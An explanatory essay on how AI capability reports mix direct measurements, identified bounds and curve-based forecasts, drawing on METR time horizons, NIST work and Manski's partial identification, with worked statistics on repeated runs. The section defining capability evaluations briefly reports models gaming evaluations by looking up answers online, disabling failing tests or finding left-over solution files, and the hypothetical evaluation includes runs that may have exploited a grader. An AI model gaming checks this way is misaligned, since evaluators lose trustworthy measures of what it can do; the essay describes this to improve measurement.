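# Separating measured results, bounds and model-based forecasts in AI capability reports

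## Three kinds of number in a capability report

A capability report describes what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Developers publish these reports when they release a system, and government institutes and independent testing organisations also publish them. Most of the evidence is numerical, such as the share of a set of problems the system solved or the length of task it can handle.

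Capability reports can contain measured results, bounds and model-based forecasts. Evaluators obtain measured results by counting outcomes on tasks that the system attempted. Bounds give a range because the records of those attempts are compatible with several values. Forecasts depend on a curve or trend that an analyst fitted to the results, and a different curve would have produced different numbers. Reports often print all three in the same form, so readers cannot tell which figures would stay the same if the assumptions changed.

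### What a capability evaluation is

A capability evaluation is a set of tasks that evaluators give to an AI model to measure what it can do in a certain area. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for independent evaluators, gives roughly this definition. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. An evaluation needs a system, a task suite, runs and a scoring rule.

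Besides the model, the system usually includes the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and settings such as how much reasoning the model may do before it answers. The company that hosts a model can also alter it without notice, for instance by storing its parameters at lower precision, and an average score may not reveal the change. The task suite is the fixed set of tasks on which evaluators test the system. A run is one attempt at one task. Evaluators often repeat each task because the same system can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. METR, a testing organisation, publishes results for new systems on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which gives six independent runs per task as its standard.

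A scoring rule turns the record of a run into a result, usually success or failure. Scoring does not always settle whether the model succeeded. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a model can score highly without solving the task by searching for the answers online, disabling the tests that its code fails, or finding a solution file left in the testing environment. Other runs leave an incomplete record. A disputed run is any attempt whose success or failure remains unsettled. METR looks for suspect runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several human reviewers then decide whether to re-score them.

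### Why every number needs a target quantity

The figure "80%" means little until the reader knows what it is 80% of. The target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand, is the exact quantity a number describes, including the system, tasks, conditions and scoring rule. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) proposed bringing this idea into AI evaluation from international guidelines for clinical trials. In its version, an evaluator specifies a metric, the population of cases to which it applies, a way of acquiring the data (including what to do about missing or inconsistent records), and a way of combining the values into a summary. The treatment of missing records belongs in the definition because two evaluators can report a "success rate" and mean different things if one counts crashed runs as failures and the other leaves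 them out.

Even with complete records, a single average can be read as an estimate of two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a system's performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider margin of error because the test contains only a sample of that population. NIST notes that two systems may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If a report gives a single accuracy figure without specifying which of the two it estimates, readers can't tell whether the system with the better score would also do better on new questions.

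Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that even a plain accuracy score is an inference, because treating it as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what capability is. A simple average, for instance, treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, instead gives each question its own difficulty and weight, so two systems with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they got different questions wrong.

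The objection is sound when the target quantity is something like "reasoning ability". It is much weaker when the target is the share of a specific set of tasks that the system completed under specific conditions, since counting successes requires a scoring rule but no theory of ability. A reader who wants to know about ability must still infer it from that share. Whether a number counts as measured therefore depends on the target quantity, and the same 80% can be a measurement of the share of tasks completed and an inference about reasoning ability.

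### Four terms and one imagined evaluation

In a hypothetical evaluation, a system attempts 100 software tasks, once each. The tasks take skilled humans from a few minutes to eight hours. On the 40 tasks that take a human less than an hour, the system succeeds 32 times and fails 8 times. On the 60 longer tasks, it succeeds 28 times and fails 22 times, and the remaining 10 runs are in dispute because the system may have exploited a flaw in the grader.

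A *direct estimate* is a value that an evaluator computes from observed outcomes on the tasks and conditions it describes, without fitting a curve. In the imagined evaluation, one example is the system's 80% completion rate on the 40 tasks that take a human less than an hour.

An *identified set* contains all the values of the target quantity that are consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. Its endpoints are called bounds. Here, the system's success rate on the full suite lies between 60% and 70%, depending on how many of the 10 disputed runs succeeded.

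A *model-conditioned estimate* is a value for a tested system that depends on the form of a fitted statistical model. An example is a 50% time horizon of three hours, read from a curve that relates the system's success to task length.

A *model-conditioned forecast* is a value for an untested system, task range or date, assuming that a fitted model or trend continues to hold. For example, if time horizons keep doubling every six months, a system that appears a year after one with a three-hour horizon will have a horizon of twelve hours.

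In the last two terms, "model" means a fitted equation, not the AI under test. Estimates and forecasts both depend on such an equation, but an evaluator can check an estimate against results from the system in question, while no such results exist yet for a forecast.

Many recent capability reports include a 50% time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which a system is predicted to succeed half the time. METR reads the value off a curve that it fits to each system's results, so the horizon is a model-conditioned estimate even though it is based on actual runs. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in regularization, which constrains how the curve is fitted, that had affected its published values. Such a correction does not affect a direct estimate, such as the share of short tasks completed.

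The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long a system can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A system's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. In METR's example, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ widely.

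A fitted curve can be checked only within its tested range, the span of task lengths or difficulties for which the suite has enough tasks. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. In the imagined evaluation, the longest tasks take eight hours, so a success rate for 40-hour tasks would be a forecast, even though the evaluators tested the system itself.

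### What ten times as much data would change

Two kinds of uncertainty affect these numbers, and we can tell them apart by asking how each would change if the evaluators collected ten times as much data of the same kind.

Testing more tasks would reduce sampling uncertainty. If the 40 short tasks are a random sample from a larger pool of such tasks, the usual 95% interval for the success rate in that pool extends about 12 percentage points either side of 80%. With 400 tasks and the same success rate, it extends about 4 points.

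Identification uncertainty would remain in a suite of 1,000 tasks with the same pattern of results. There would be 600 successes, 300 failures and 100 disputed runs, so the success rate would still lie between 60% and 70%. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the formal distinction to Tjalling Koopmans's work in 1949. Koopmans asked what an investigator could conclude from complete knowledge of the probability distribution behind the observations, which no finite sample provides. Whatever would still be unknown is a problem of identification. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, make the same point about surveys, where adding respondents does not resolve the uncertainty caused by non-response if people keep declining at the same rate. Data of a different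 type can help, such as administrative records on the incomes of people who declined to report them. For disputed runs, the counterpart would be a fuller log or a second check that the system could not exploit.

Measurement errors can persist in the same way. METR times skilled contractors to estimate how long its tasks take a human. It believes these times probably overstate what an expert would need, because the contractors know less about the task than someone who does such work daily. Timing ten times as many tasks with similar contractors would not remove that bias.

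Both sorts of uncertainty affect fitted curves. More tasks of up to eight hours would help an analyst reject curves that fit badly in that range, which would make the estimate of the three-hour horizon more certain. They would do little to support a claim about 40-hour tasks, because two curves can agree closely up to eight hours and then diverge.

### Starting from what the data alone imply

Econometricians have methods for working with identification uncertainty instead of assuming it away. They call a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow its possible values, but not to a single one. Scattered examples go back to the 1930s, and a systematic literature has developed since the 1990s, much of it from Manski's work.

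Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes an analysis that starts with only the data and basic conditions on how the sample came about, and finds every value consistent with them. The analyst then adds assumptions in steps and reports how each one changes the set of possible values. The steps may end in a single value, but Molinari's goal is to show readers how much of the answer comes from the data and how much from the assumptions. An analyst can also work in the opposite direction, starting with assumptions strong enough to yield one value and relaxing the more doubtful ones.

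With no assumption about the disputed runs, the success rate on the full suite lies between 60% and 70%. Settled runs on longer tasks succeeded 56% of the time. If the analyst assumes that the rate of genuine success in the disputed runs is within 20 percentage points of that figure, the range narrows to about 64% to 68%. If the analyst assumes that the two rates are equal, the result is a single value of about 66%. This last assumption is a version of what statisticians call missing at random, which means that the reason an outcome is missing has nothing to do with what the outcome was. It is doubtful here because a system might well be more likely to exploit a grader on tasks that it cannot otherwise solve.

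Manski first stated his law of decreasing credibility in a 2003 book: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." Stronger assumptions give a narrower answer, but fewer people have reason to believe it. In one of his examples, three clinicians each treat a group of patients. The records bound the probability of survival between 0.4 and 0.7 for the first group, 0.2 and 0.6 for the second, and 0.5 and 1 for the third. An analyst who assumes that all three groups share the same probability can narrow it to the values common to all three ranges, 0.5 to 0.6. This much narrower range depends entirely on the assumption, which may be wrong if one of the clinicians sees sicker patients.

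The law gives no method for deciding how credible an assumption is, and Manski accepts that credibility is hard to define. Some have also complained that the ranges are often too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran, who had helped to propose a similar analysis of survey non-response in 1954, later played it down for that reason. Dominitz and Manski report that recent US election polls commonly have response rates below 2%. The width of the range equals the share of missing answers, so without further assumptions such a poll would leave a candidate's support almost wholly undetermined. They suggest looking for moderate assumptions that people can defend, such as a limit on how far non-respondents differ from respondents. If the range is still wide, writers in this tradition hold that researchers should accept the weaker conclusion. The imagined evaluation is an easier case, because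 only a tenth of its runs are in dispute.

### How to sort a number

Readers and writers of capability reports can classify a number by asking four questions once they know its target quantity.

1. **Did the evaluators observe this quantity?** They did if the system attempted the tasks in question under the conditions in question, and the number follows from counting or averaging the results. The number is then a direct estimate, provided that the answer to the next question is no.
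2. **Would another admissible treatment of missing or disputed outcomes change it?** A treatment is admissible if neither the scoring rule nor the evidence excludes it. If the number changes, the data support an identified set, and a single value needs an assumption beside it.
3. **Would another reasonable curve change it?** A reasonable curve is one that fits the observed results about as well. A number that moves with the choice of curve is a model-conditioned estimate.
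4. **Does it concern something that nobody tested?** If it describes a later system, a future date or tasks outside the tested range, it is a model-conditioned forecast, however well the curve fits the existing results.

A number can be of more than one kind. The three-hour horizon is a model-based estimate because fitting a different curve could change it. It also needs a range, because it would be longer if the evaluators counted all 10 disputed runs as successes and shorter if they counted them as failures.

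A claim can stay true even when the number behind it changes. The claim that the system completed more than half of the suite is true at both 60% and 70%, so it doesn't depend on the dispute over the grader, but the claim that it completed two thirds does. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) applies this reasoning to past benchmark results. Where enough evidence survives, it reports which conclusions change and which stay the same across the interpretations it allows of how the evaluator scored the runs. It also records where evidence is missing.

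## How and why reports mix the three

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon in March 2025 and calculated it for models released since 2019. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at 59 minutes. In a December 2025 online post, *How to game the METR plot*, a critic read a chart of the same model's results as showing a success rate of almost 60%, plus or minus 15 points, on tasks that take a human one to two hours. It seems odd that the model could complete more than half of these tasks when its predicted success rate is only 50% for 59-minute tasks.

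### Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes

The paper's results section gives 59 minutes, although the abstract gives "around 50 minutes". When METR (2026) released a larger task suite in January, it listed 56 minutes for the original suite, with a 95% interval of 28 to 94 minutes, and 60 minutes for the new one. The 60% success rate is only an approximate reading of a chart, but we can compare it with the fitted curve's prediction.

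METR's curve gives the chance of success on a task as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues put the system's 80% horizon at around 15 minutes, which together with the 50% horizon of 59 minutes implies a β of about 1. The curve therefore predicts success on about 50% of one-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

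The actual results fell more abruptly than the curve. On tasks of one to two hours, the system did better than predicted, and the critic noted that the curve is below the 95% interval around the observed success rate. By his reading, the system completed none of the tasks of two to four hours. A logistic curve can't stay near 60% and then drop suddenly to zero, so the best fit is too low for the shorter tasks and too high for the longer ones.

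The two figures are compatible because they estimate different quantities. The 60% is a direct estimate of success on the tasks in one band. The 59 minutes is a model-based estimate that draws on every task in the suite, from one-second multiple-choice questions to software projects of around 30 hours. A reader who mistook the 59 minutes for an observed limit would expect the system to fail most 90-minute tasks, but it completed more than half of the tasks in that band.

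Both figures are based on little data. According to the critic, the suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours. Six of these took more than two hours, and most of the six were cybersecurity contests. A system that could solve a quarter of all such tasks would still fail all six in a random sample about 18% of the time.

### What METR's own researcher said

Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, addressed misreadings of the time horizon in a note METR published in January 2026. He stood by the core results but thought many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support. METR had reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Comparisons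 between systems are somewhat more precise, because different systems tend to succeed on the same tasks, but he still saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

Kwa also warned against reading too much into horizons. Using similar methods, METR had found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks. A 50% horizon doesn't mean that people can hand all shorter tasks to the system, since some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so it isn't an independent check on reliability, and better results on hard tasks can lower it.

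He was more confident in the trend than in any one system's horizon. Horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude since 2019, so a twofold error in one of them barely changes the estimated growth rate. He considered that rate, one doubling every six to seven months, among the most important numbers in the paper. He was less sure about the recent acceleration. A colleague, Tom Cunningham, had pointed out that METR had not timed humans on most of the longer tasks, so errors in the estimated lengths of those tasks could distort the trend for 2025.

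### Claims about systems that nobody tested

Academic papers often generalize results from the system they tested to AI as a whole. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched the scholarly database OpenAlex for papers on large language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 records, 18,574 met their criteria, which required a quantitative result for at least one named model on an applied task. They used a language model to extract details from the titles and abstracts, and from the full text of 4,766 papers. They then measured how far each tested model was behind the best one publicly available at the time, mainly using the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of model capability on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

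The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best available, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag behind the best model grew by about 4 points a year. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about AI in general, although the studies had tested particular models. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave the date of the evaluation. Among full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on.

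The 10.45-point figure depends on evaluation dates that Gringras and Salahshoor had to impute, because most papers did not state them. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Imputation may not account for the whole difference, because researchers who record their dates may also be more likely to test recent models. The abstract gives both figures, so readers can see that there is much stronger evidence that a gap exists than for how large it is.

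The audit has other limits. Gringras and Salahshoor did not have the resources for people to code the whole collection, so they instead compared the answers of different language models on 150 records. They estimate that their search found about 60% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas they checked. They did not repeat any evaluations with newer models, so they do not know which published findings would change.

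The audit does not sort results into measurements, bounds and fitted values, so it can't show how often reports confuse them, but it is relevant to whether a claim matches its target quantity. Gringras and Salahshoor give the hypothetical example of a study in which GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, performs badly at medical diagnosis without tools or a reasoning mode. The abstract concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". The observed failure rate is a direct estimate, but the conclusion covers systems that nobody tested, so it is in effect a forecast with no fitted trend to support it. The 52.5% figure suggests that such claims are common in academic papers, but it is weak evidence about the reports that AI developers publish.

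### Manski's names for the patterns

Policy analysts have similar habits. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), Manski used the phrase "incredible certitude" for exact predictions and firm conclusions that rest on weak assumptions. One of his examples is the US Congressional Budget Office, which gave single figures, with no measure of uncertainty, for how proposed laws would affect the federal budget years ahead. He distinguished six practices, and each has a counterpart in capability reporting.

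| Practice | Meaning | Example in capability reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional certitude | People generally accept a figure as accurate, although it may not be | Commentators repeat a time horizon without its interval |
| Duelling certitudes | Analysts make different assumptions and reach conflicting results, each without expressing doubt | One forecaster assumes that horizons double every 196 days and another assumes 89 days |
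| Conflating science and advocacy | An analyst chooses assumptions because they lead to a preferred conclusion | A developer scores disputed runs in whichever way keeps its system below a safety threshold |
| Wishful extrapolation | An analyst applies results to new circumstances on assumptions that are hard to defend | A researcher turns a result for one older model into a claim about AI in general |
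| Illogical certitude | An analyst draws a firm conclusion that does not follow from the premises | A reader infers from a two-hour horizon that the system can do any task shorter than two hours |
| Media overreach | Journalists report findings too early or exaggerate them | A headline leaves out which model the researchers tested |

METR published both doubling times in its January 2026 release, 196 days for the trend since 2019 and 89 days for the trend since 2024, so the conflict arises only when people quote one without the other. The advocacy example is hypothetical. None of the cases above shows that anyone chose assumptions to reach a preferred result.

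### Why it happens

Charts are one cause, because a time-horizon chart usually shows each system as a single point, however the analysts obtained its value. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, could not run in the software that METR used for its longer tasks, so Kwa and colleagues gave it a score of zero on all of them. This was reasonable, because the much stronger GPT-3 also scored zero, and removing the imputed scores made almost no difference. But GPT-2's point still rests partly on imputed scores, and readers can't tell this from its position on the chart. An organisation that keeps track of where each value came from can easily mark such points. In its January 2026 chart, for example, METR used two colours for the three oldest models to show that it had carried their values over from the previous suite.

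Confidence intervals can also mislead, because they usually cover only sampling uncertainty. METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap. It repeatedly resamples its own data, drawing groups of similar tasks, then tasks within them, then runs, and refits the curve each time. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval, which shows how much the horizon might change with a different sample of similar tasks. Witkin objected in *Against the METR graph* that the procedure treats the human completion times as fixed, although METR had only a few timings for each task. The procedure also uses the same type of curve for every fit.

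In a March reanalysis, METR (2026) confirmed that its intervals leave out errors in task length. It estimated that about 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. A rough correction for these errors lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the longest at about 12 hours, by 25% to 40%, though METR stressed that the size of the correction was very uncertain. Adding more tasks with equally noisy lengths would not remove the error, because the noise biases the fitted curve in a consistent direction.

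Witkin went further and argued that METR could not calculate valid intervals for the human times, because it recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks and the same people provided times for several tasks. Kwa and colleagues had tested how random timing errors would affect the long-run trend, and Kwa later reported that the effect was minimal. That test addresses part of the objection, but it would not detect a systematic error, such as overestimates that are largest for the longest tasks.

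Summaries often leave out the conditions that give a number its meaning. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the capabilities index, has a web page called *METR Time Horizons* that presents METR's values as durations "based on the longest task that the model can complete". The page's methodology section later describes the logistic curve, but the opening description turns a fitted value into an observed maximum. It is also wrong, because systems can complete some tasks longer than their 50% horizon. Witkin makes a similar complaint about METR's own public summary, which refers to the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. That phrase omits that the agents succeed only half the time and that the tasks come mainly from software work.

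A risk rating can compress the evidence even more. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI's report on the model's capabilities and risks. OpenAI rated the model's persuasive ability "Medium", although its voice output rated low and its text output only "marginally" crossed the threshold from low to medium. The system card included these details, but a reader who saw only the rating would not know how close the result was.

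Saturation makes the problem worse as systems improve. To measure a horizon accurately, evaluators need many tasks of about that length that the system completes about half the time, and a suite has fewer such tasks for stronger systems. METR's original suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The January 2026 version had 31, although METR had measured human times for only 5 of these and estimated the rest. With the new suite, the upper limit of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

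Claude Opus 4.6 was soon also near the limit of what the new suite could measure. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it provided little evidence about where the system's success rate would approach zero. When METR excluded the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, the horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Strong results on a few machine-learning research tasks explained most of the difference.

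METR also tried replacing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. This improved the system's record, but its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve flatter, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves also changed the result. The horizon was still an estimate for a tested system, but near the edge of the suite it depended heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, as an extrapolation does.

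There is less direct evidence about incentives. Kwa explained that METR kept its two-parameter curve partly to make the method easy to understand, and partly because it had too few tasks to fit a more flexible curve. Companies also need clear categories for their own decisions. Samadi points out that OpenAI's safety framework requires certain safeguards when a system crosses a capability threshold, so someone has to decide from mixed results whether it has.

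Researchers may also get more attention for a simple, dramatic figure. Witkin argues that METR should have led with its results on the messier half of its tasks, which more closely resemble real work. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on those tasks, and he believes those results would have had much less impact. Gringras and Salahshoor found that researchers typically report one headline figure, but their audit could not establish why researchers tested the models they did.

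### The case for a single figure

A single figure lets readers compare very different systems. Kwa and colleagues developed the time horizon because individual benchmarks quickly become too easy, and no existing test could usefully compare GPT-2 with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released five years later. Replying to *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee argued that one number is a reasonable summary because systems consistently do worse on longer tasks. Another reader had estimated the horizons without a logistic curve, using only results from tasks close to each length, and found somewhat wider intervals but a similar trend.

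The choice of scale still affects how large the differences look. Another commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, had overall scores of about 75%, 70% and 66% on METR's tasks. Their horizons on the original suite were 289, 138 and 94 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about five percentage points higher than GPT-5 but had about twice the horizon. Both comparisons are based on the same runs, and neither shows that one system is twice as capable as the other.

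Publishing one figure for each system is reasonable because it helps readers compare them, especially when the figures are far apart. That doesn't justify leaving out the interval or not disclosing that the figure comes from a fitted curve, because readers can still compare systems when a report includes this information.

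## Reporting what was measured

An evaluator computes a direct estimate by dividing successes by attempts. It is harder to state what that rate describes and to work out how much chance could have affected it.

### Fixing the conditions

The evaluator has to settle the system version, tools, budget and scoring rule before counting any results, because changing any of them changes what is being measured. METR does some of this on a small development set of tasks, where its staff choose a scaffold for a new model and correct spurious failures. They then test the system on a separate, larger set. If they tuned the scaffold on the test tasks, the success rate would partly reflect the tuning.

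Each run also has limits on time and on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. METR checks afterwards whether the token budget was sufficient. A system that fails because it runs out of tokens might have succeeded with a larger budget, so a report needs to give the limit beside the rate. It should also say how many runs the evaluators restarted or left out. METR often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. A report should treat disputed runs separately, since they can make the result a range instead of a single rate.

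When software can't check an answer mechanically, evaluators often use another language model as the grader, which makes the grader part of the scoring rule. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) divides the error in such scores into components, one of which comes from graders scoring particular systems more generously than others. Adding test questions doesn't reduce that component, because a grader that scores one system two points too high on 100 questions will also do so on 10,000. Only additional graders can average the error out. An evaluator with a single grader can still report a direct estimate by naming the grader and limiting the claim to its scores.

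### These tasks, or tasks like them

A success rate can describe the tasks tested or a wider population of similar tasks, and evaluators usually care about the wider population. Binette and Reiter give the example of Format-Following, a benchmark of 494 instructions to format data in a particular way. It is meant to show how well a model would handle similar formatting tasks.

The margin of error depends on whether a report estimates benchmark accuracy (on the questions in the test) or generalized accuracy (on the wider population of questions). NIST examined both in AI 800-3, using 22 models and three benchmarks. Evaluators usually calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST found that this produces a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. The formula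 counts differences between questions as a source of uncertainty, which makes sense if the evaluator could have drawn other questions. For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator has already tested every question, so the only uncertainty comes from the system answering the same question differently on different runs.

NIST also fitted generalized linear mixed models, which estimate a difficulty for each question and an ability for each system. These gave similar accuracy figures with narrower intervals, but required more assumptions about the data. An accuracy figure from such a model is an estimate that depends on those assumptions, even when it nearly matches the simple average.

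A claim about a population of tasks also depends on the mix of tasks in it. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, imagine a population of two tasks. An agent succeeds 20% of the time on one and 80% of the time on the other. If users request the harder task three times as often as the easier one, the agent's overall success rate is 35%. If they request the easier one three times as often, the same agent's rate is 65%. Running the two tasks more often would not show which mix is right. The mix affects scores on real benchmarks too. In NIST's tests, the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, were particularly difficult for the 22 models, so a version with more chemistry would give lower scores.

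### Why repeated runs are not independent evidence

Suppose a system attempts 40 tasks five times each and succeeds in 120 of the 200 runs, a rate of 60%. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from 53% to 67%.

Repeated runs of the same task tend to end the same way. A system that fails a task once because it lacks some piece of knowledge will probably fail it again. Suppose the correlation between any two runs of a task is 0.8, where 0 means that one result doesn't help predict the other and 1 means that they always match. The variance of the sum of five runs is the sum of five variances, one for each run, and twenty covariances, one for each ordered pair of different runs. Each covariance is 0.8 times the variance of a single run, so the total is 5 + 20 × 0.8 = 21 times that variance.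 If the runs were independent, the covariances would be zero and the total would be only 5 times that variance.

The ratio of 21 to 5 is 4.2. Survey statisticians call this ratio the design effect, and for k runs with correlation ρ it equals 1 + (k − 1)ρ. Dividing 200 by 4.2 shows that the 200 runs give about as much information as 48 independent runs. The standard error grows by the square root of 4.2, from 3.5 points to about 7, and the 95% interval widens to 46–74%.

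An evaluator can calculate the standard error without knowing the correlation between runs. They calculate a success rate for each task, then divide the standard deviation of the 40 rates by √40. This works because the spread of the task rates already reflects how strongly the runs agree. A bootstrap also works if it resamples tasks together with all their runs.

Milletarì and Kundu organise the problem as a hierarchy. Scenarios, such as retail or banking, contain tasks, and an agent makes repeated attempts at each task. For M tasks with N attempts each, they divide the variance of the average success rate into two parts:

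variance = τ²/M + q/(MN)

Here τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities across tasks. For a task with success probability p, the variance of one attempt is p(1 − p), and q is the average of that variance across tasks. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives an equivalent formula for benchmark questions. More attempts per task reduce only the q term, while more tasks reduce both terms. In the example, τ² is 0.192 and q is 0.048, so differences between tasks account for about 95% of the variance.

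The formula shows what an evaluator would gain from other designs with the same success rate and correlation.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error for the wider population | Standard error for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 5 runs each | 200 | 7.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 40 tasks, 20 runs each | 800 | 7.0 points | 0.8 points |
| 80 tasks, 5 runs each | 400 | 5.0 points | 1.1 points |
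| 200 tasks, 1 run each | 200 | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |

Quadrupling the runs on the same 40 tasks halves the error for those 40 tasks but barely reduces it for the population. For a claim about the population, the best use of 200 runs is one run on each of 200 tasks. But with one run per task, the evaluator cannot tell how much of the variation is run-to-run noise, and so could not compute the 1.5 points in the last row. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs per question for this reason.

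Whether an evaluator should repeat runs or add questions depends on the tasks. NIST compared two parts of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One consists of word problems about simple tables and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently from run to run than each logic question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. An evaluator would therefore benefit more from repeated runs when testing logic and from additional questions when testing tables.

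Ignoring how attempts are grouped by task can make an estimate look far more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and got an average success rate of 48%. The standard error was 7.3 percentage points when they kept attempts grouped by task and 2.5 points when they pooled all 400 as if each were a separate task. The pooled standard error kept shrinking as they added attempts, up to 100 per task, even though the simulation still had only 20 tasks.

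### How strongly real runs agree

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 systems on 228 tasks. In 83% of system-task pairs, the system either succeeded on every run or failed on every run. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent and a logistic curve based on task length gave the right chance of success for each task. Even independent runs agree fairly often because many tasks are much too easy or much too hard for a given system.

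Some of the gap between 83% and 60% arises because the curve ignores differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. The gap doesn't mean that one run influences the next, but a second run of a task mostly repeats the result of the first, so it adds little evidence about the success rate. When Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's time horizons, one of their models gave each run less weight if the system had attempted the same task many times.

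On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved about a third, and sometimes solved the rest. These results give a rough idea of the correlation between runs on the same task within that band. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on each task it sometimes solved, the correlation would be about 0.67, and METR's six runs per task would provide about as much information as 1.4 independent runs. If it had a 50% chance on every task in the band, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of them.

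### Counting families as well as tasks

Tasks can resemble one another too. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and a system that solves one member of a family is more likely to solve the others. If the resemblance is strong, the suite may contain little more independent evidence than 79 unrelated tasks would. Nguyen and Fithian used the family as the unit when they calculated intervals for comparisons between their fitted curves. Format-Following similarly has 494 items but only 248 types of format. If a report gives the numbers of families, tasks and runs, readers can check whether its interval is plausible.

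When tasks come in families, the success rate also depends on how they are weighted. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks, of which 10 belong to one family and the other 10 each have a family of their own. A system solves all 10 related tasks and 4 of the others. Its success rate is 70% if every task counts equally, but about 45% if every family does, because it succeeds on 5 of the 11 families. The first figure estimates success on a randomly drawn task, and the second estimates success on a randomly drawn family. METR uses an intermediate weighting when it fits its curves, dividing each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. Both figures are direct estimates, but a report that gives one without stating the weighting leaves it unclear which quantity is being estimated.

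### When a system never succeeds

The usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when a system fails every time. The measured success rate p is then zero, so the standard error is also zero, which would imply that the evaluator knows the system can never succeed. Milletarì and Kundu warn against that reading.

When a system fails every trial, a better approach is to report how high its true success rate could be without making those failures surprising. If the system succeeds with probability p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Unless n is small, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred independent failures therefore rule out success rates above roughly 3% at the 95% confidence level. With ten failures, the exact bound is 26%, while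 3/n gives 30%.

The trials must be independent with respect to the quantity being estimated. If a system fails all 200 runs on 40 tasks, the upper bound on its success rate across the wider population of tasks is about 3/40 (7.5%), not 3/200 (1.5%). Suppose the system always solves 5% of tasks in the population and never solves the rest. About 13% of the time, a random sample of 40 tasks would contain none of the solvable ones, and the system would fail every run however often the evaluator repeated each task.

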